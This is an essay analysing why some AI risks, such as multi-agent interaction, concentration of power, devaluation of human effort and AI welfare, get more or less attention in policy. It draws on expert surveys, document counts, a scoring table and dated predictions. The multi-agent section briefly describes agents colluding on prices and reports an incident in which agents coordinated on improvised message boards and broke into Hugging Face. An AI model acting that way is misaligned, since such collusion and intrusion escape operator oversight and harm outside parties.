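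Experts consider concentration of power almost exactly as severe as cyberattacks and weapons, so differences in perceived severity cannot explain why federal documents give it so much less attention. They mention it less than a fifth as often, and only one sets out measures against it, compared with 48 for cyberattacks and weapons.

The experts gave concentration of power an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. When everyone in the survey chose up to three top concerns, 23.5% picked concentration of power, second only to cyberattacks and weapons at 26.8%.

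Multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort did not make the top five, but experts gave each at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with those efforts. The survey is almost no guide to AI welfare, because its scale of harm did not include harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues warn against taking the low ratings as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant.

The percentages deserve more doubt than the ranking. Some participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. The participants were also specialists in AI risk without proven skill at forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for a far worse one that kills at least 800 million people. The ranking is also uncertain, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth.

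### Applying the questions

#### Multi-agent risks

Two shops might each let an AI agent set prices, and the agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. Or one agent's error might spread through thousands of others that rely on its output. Testers can run many copies of one model together before release, but they can't reproduce all the agents from other companies that it will interact with.

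Responsibility is just as hard to assign. Hung and colleagues note that the rules on AI agents' contracts and on who is responsible for the harm agents cause are still underdeveloped. Financial regulators and competition authorities are in charge of dealing with some of the possible harms, such as market crashes and price-fixing.

The research community is larger than the nine mentions suggest. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funds work on how AI systems interact. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research topics by importance and tractability, and research on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked high. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 109 people claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, more than the 84 who claimed it in cyberattacks and weapons.

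Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and the US testing centre announced an initiative on standards for agents in February. Both concern agents in general, so interactions between agents are only part of their subject.

The visible event came that summer, when OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on improvised message boards and broke into Hugging Face. Officials have mostly discussed the incident as hacking and loss of control, but explaining how the agents got so far requires looking at how they worked together. A rule against cascading failures should also meet less resistance than one that redistributes income, because no group obviously gains from such failures.

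#### Concentration of power

Many people share power today partly because economies and governments need their work, their thinking and their consent. Saeri and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that AI could weaken each of these needs. A strike would achieve little if machines could do the work, and officials could not stop an unlawful order by refusing it if the government no longer needed them to carry it out.

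No test of a single model can detect this. Making the developer answerable is not a simple fix either, because developers may be among those who gain. Competition authorities are responsible for addressing part of the problem. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it intended to require the company to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. But competition authorities have no power over a government that uses AI to stop depending on its own citizens.

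Competition lawyers, economists and a growing number of AI safety researchers work on the subject, but they form several separate communities. The Delhi summit of February 2026 addressed a milder side of it by making access to computing power one of its themes. There has been no single event to point to, and any serious measure would take something away from powerful people.

#### Devaluation of human effort

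A translator's clients may now pay only for checking a machine's draft. Even if painters and songwriters keep the same income, people may value their work less once software can produce thousands of similar pieces. Developers can test whether a model translates well, but that doesn't show what people will pay translators in five years. The effect also comes from the industry as a whole.

This risk was visible in the 2023 strike by Hollywood's writers, which lasted 148 days and was partly over AI. The union contract that they won limits how studios may use AI, and Congress played no part in it. Labour ministries and copyright offices each oversee part of the problem, and unions, economists and artists' groups study it or campaign on it.

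The main official action in 2026 also concerned copyright, which was one subject of the AI Office's first formal questions to developers in August. Copyright protects particular works, so it doesn't help an illustrator whose skill has lost its value if nobody copied a drawing. Broader protection would require deciding how to divide the gains from automation.

#### AI welfare

If some AI systems can suffer, then training, running and deleting them raise moral questions. There is no accepted test for whether a system can suffer. A system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any.

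It is unusually clear who is responsible, because the developer decides how to treat its model. Philosophers and a few organisations, such as the non-profit Eleos AI Research, work on the subject. Anthropic employs researchers to study it, and in January 2026 published a "constitution" for its model Claude that treats the model's moral status as an open question.

No government office is responsible for addressing possible harm to AI systems. The closest thing to a visible case of such harm was a Google engineer's claim in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient. Google and most experts rejected the claim, so it did not establish that anyone had been harmed. Lawmakers in Utah and Idaho have instead barred legal personhood for AI. Duties to AI systems could be expensive for their owners and users.

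#### Comparing the answers

The scores below count a "yes" as one point and a "partly" as half a point. The first two rows describe the situation in 2023. The last row is a risk that should be a hard case for the scheme.

| Risk | Testable on one model | One developer answerable | Existing office | Funded experts | Visible event | No fight over gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 5 |
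| Loss of control, 2023 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Devaluation of human effort | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | 2 |
| AI welfare | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | 1.5 |
| Concentration of power | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 1 |
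| Environmental harm | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 4 |

The scores are crude. They give each question the same weight, and a reasonable person could change several answers by half a point, though the broad order is harder to change. Multi-agent risks now look much like loss of control did in 2023, although they ranked near the bottom of the federal count. Concentration of power comes last, even though experts rate it among the most severe risks, because it fits badly with frameworks built around testing a model.

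### Two awkward cases

#### Environmental harm

Developers can measure the electricity a model uses, and environmental agencies and well-funded experts on pollution and climate have existed for decades. Only 38 of the 684 federal documents mention environmental harm, and only two set out measures, although the score of 4 suggests substantial coverage. The same number mention AI pursuing its own goals, but ten of those set out measures.

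Experts don't dismiss the environmental risk. Those who rated it put the chance of catastrophe at 12% even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it, the same as for cyberattacks and weapons. But only 34 rated it, the fewest for any risk.

One explanation is that the collection leaves out general laws such as environmental law, which applies to a data centre whether or not it mentions AI. A company that installs gas turbines needs a permit whatever its computers do, but before 2023 a company whose model explained how to grow a pathogen had no comparable duty. Existing offices may therefore lead to new AI rules only where their powers don't already cover the developer.

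The third question could be narrowed to whether an office is responsible for handling the harm but lacks power over AI companies. The answer for environmental harm would then be no, and its score would be 3. Concentration of power would drop to 0.5 because competition authorities already have power over AI companies. The change is sensible, but anyone can rescue a theory by rewriting the question it failed, so the narrower question needs to succeed on a new risk before it deserves much trust.

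Another, less charitable explanation is that the fight over gains and losses may outweigh the other five answers, because many governments want data centres for the investment they bring. Document counts can't show which explanation is right.

#### Bias and privacy

Bias scores poorly on the questions about developers, because an employer can use the same model fairly or unfairly. People also still disagree about what fairness requires. Yet 87 federal documents mention unfair discrimination, and 37 of them set out measures, a depth of 42.5%, which is almost the same as for cyberattacks and weapons. More than twice as many documents mention privacy.

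Rights law came to cover risks such as job loss and data leaks. A person harmed in one of these ways may have a legal claim, and a court or regulator can act on it without first agreeing on a capability threshold. Italy's data protection authority, for example, did not need to test what ChatGPT could do before acting against it in 2023.

A claim under rights law requires a victim with a right that already exists. A novelist whose book a company copied to train a model may have a claim, but a translator whose only harm is getting less work does not. Concentration of power harms everyone a little, which makes it hard for any one person to sue. An AI system that could suffer would have no standing in court.

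Rights-based coverage also survives different political shocks. The British and American institutes stopped working on bias in 2025, but laws against discrimination stayed in force. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the MIT survey and runs technology at an AI governance company, told TechTarget that a model can resist every attack and still raise ethical and legal problems when an employer asks it whom to hire.

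The six questions therefore predict only whether company frameworks, testing institutes and laws on frontier models will cover a risk. A low score can mean that institutions will ignore the risk or deal with it elsewhere.

### Does one risk take attention from another?

If the total amount of attention is fixed, each newly covered risk will take attention from another. The best test of this comes from three headline experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran on the public between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Overall, they found that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from immediate harms. Participants read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

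The individual experiments were less consistent than the overall finding suggests. In the first, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms too. In the second, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. That drop would have supported the critics, but the third and largest experiment found no such effect.

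*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. A philosophical review, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), argues that the claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms is largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk.

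Staff and budgets are a different matter, but the clearest case doesn't quite fit the critics' fear that present harms would lose out. Britain's institute stopped working on bias and started working on crime, which is also a present harm.

Work on multi-agent risks would probably compete most directly with work on loss of control for staff, because both require people who can build realistic environments for AI agents and work out what the agents did. An institute with about a hundred technical specialists can't move ten of them to a new subject without slowing its other work. Work on concentration of power would require economists and competition lawyers, so it would take up less of the testers' time.

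### Four predictions

The scores and the awkward cases lead to four predictions that could prove wrong:

- By 31 December 2027, at least one of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI will publish a capability threshold specifically for groups of interacting agents. Their current thresholds centre on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of control. If none of them does this, a visible event and willing experts matter less than the score assumes.
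- Harmful manipulation will still be one of the four risks that the EU Code requires companies to assess on 31 December 2027, but no company will have publicly delayed a model because it crossed a threshold for manipulation. One such delay would show that a risk can get firm treatment despite political disputes about what it includes.
- If researchers repeat the count of US federal documents at the end of 2028 with the same method, fewer than 5% will mention concentration of power, compared with 3.1% now. Some documents in the collection took up to 664 days to go from proposal to law, so even a bill introduced this month might not pass before autumn 2028. A much higher share would suggest that experts' views on severity influence legislators more than the six questions allow.
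- By 31 December 2028, no law on frontier models in the EU, California, New York or Illinois will explicitly require developers to assess the devaluation of human effort or AI welfare. Creative workers will get new protection mainly from copyright, employment law and union contracts. A duty in any of those four places would mean that laws on frontier models can take in risks that nobody knows how to test on a single model.
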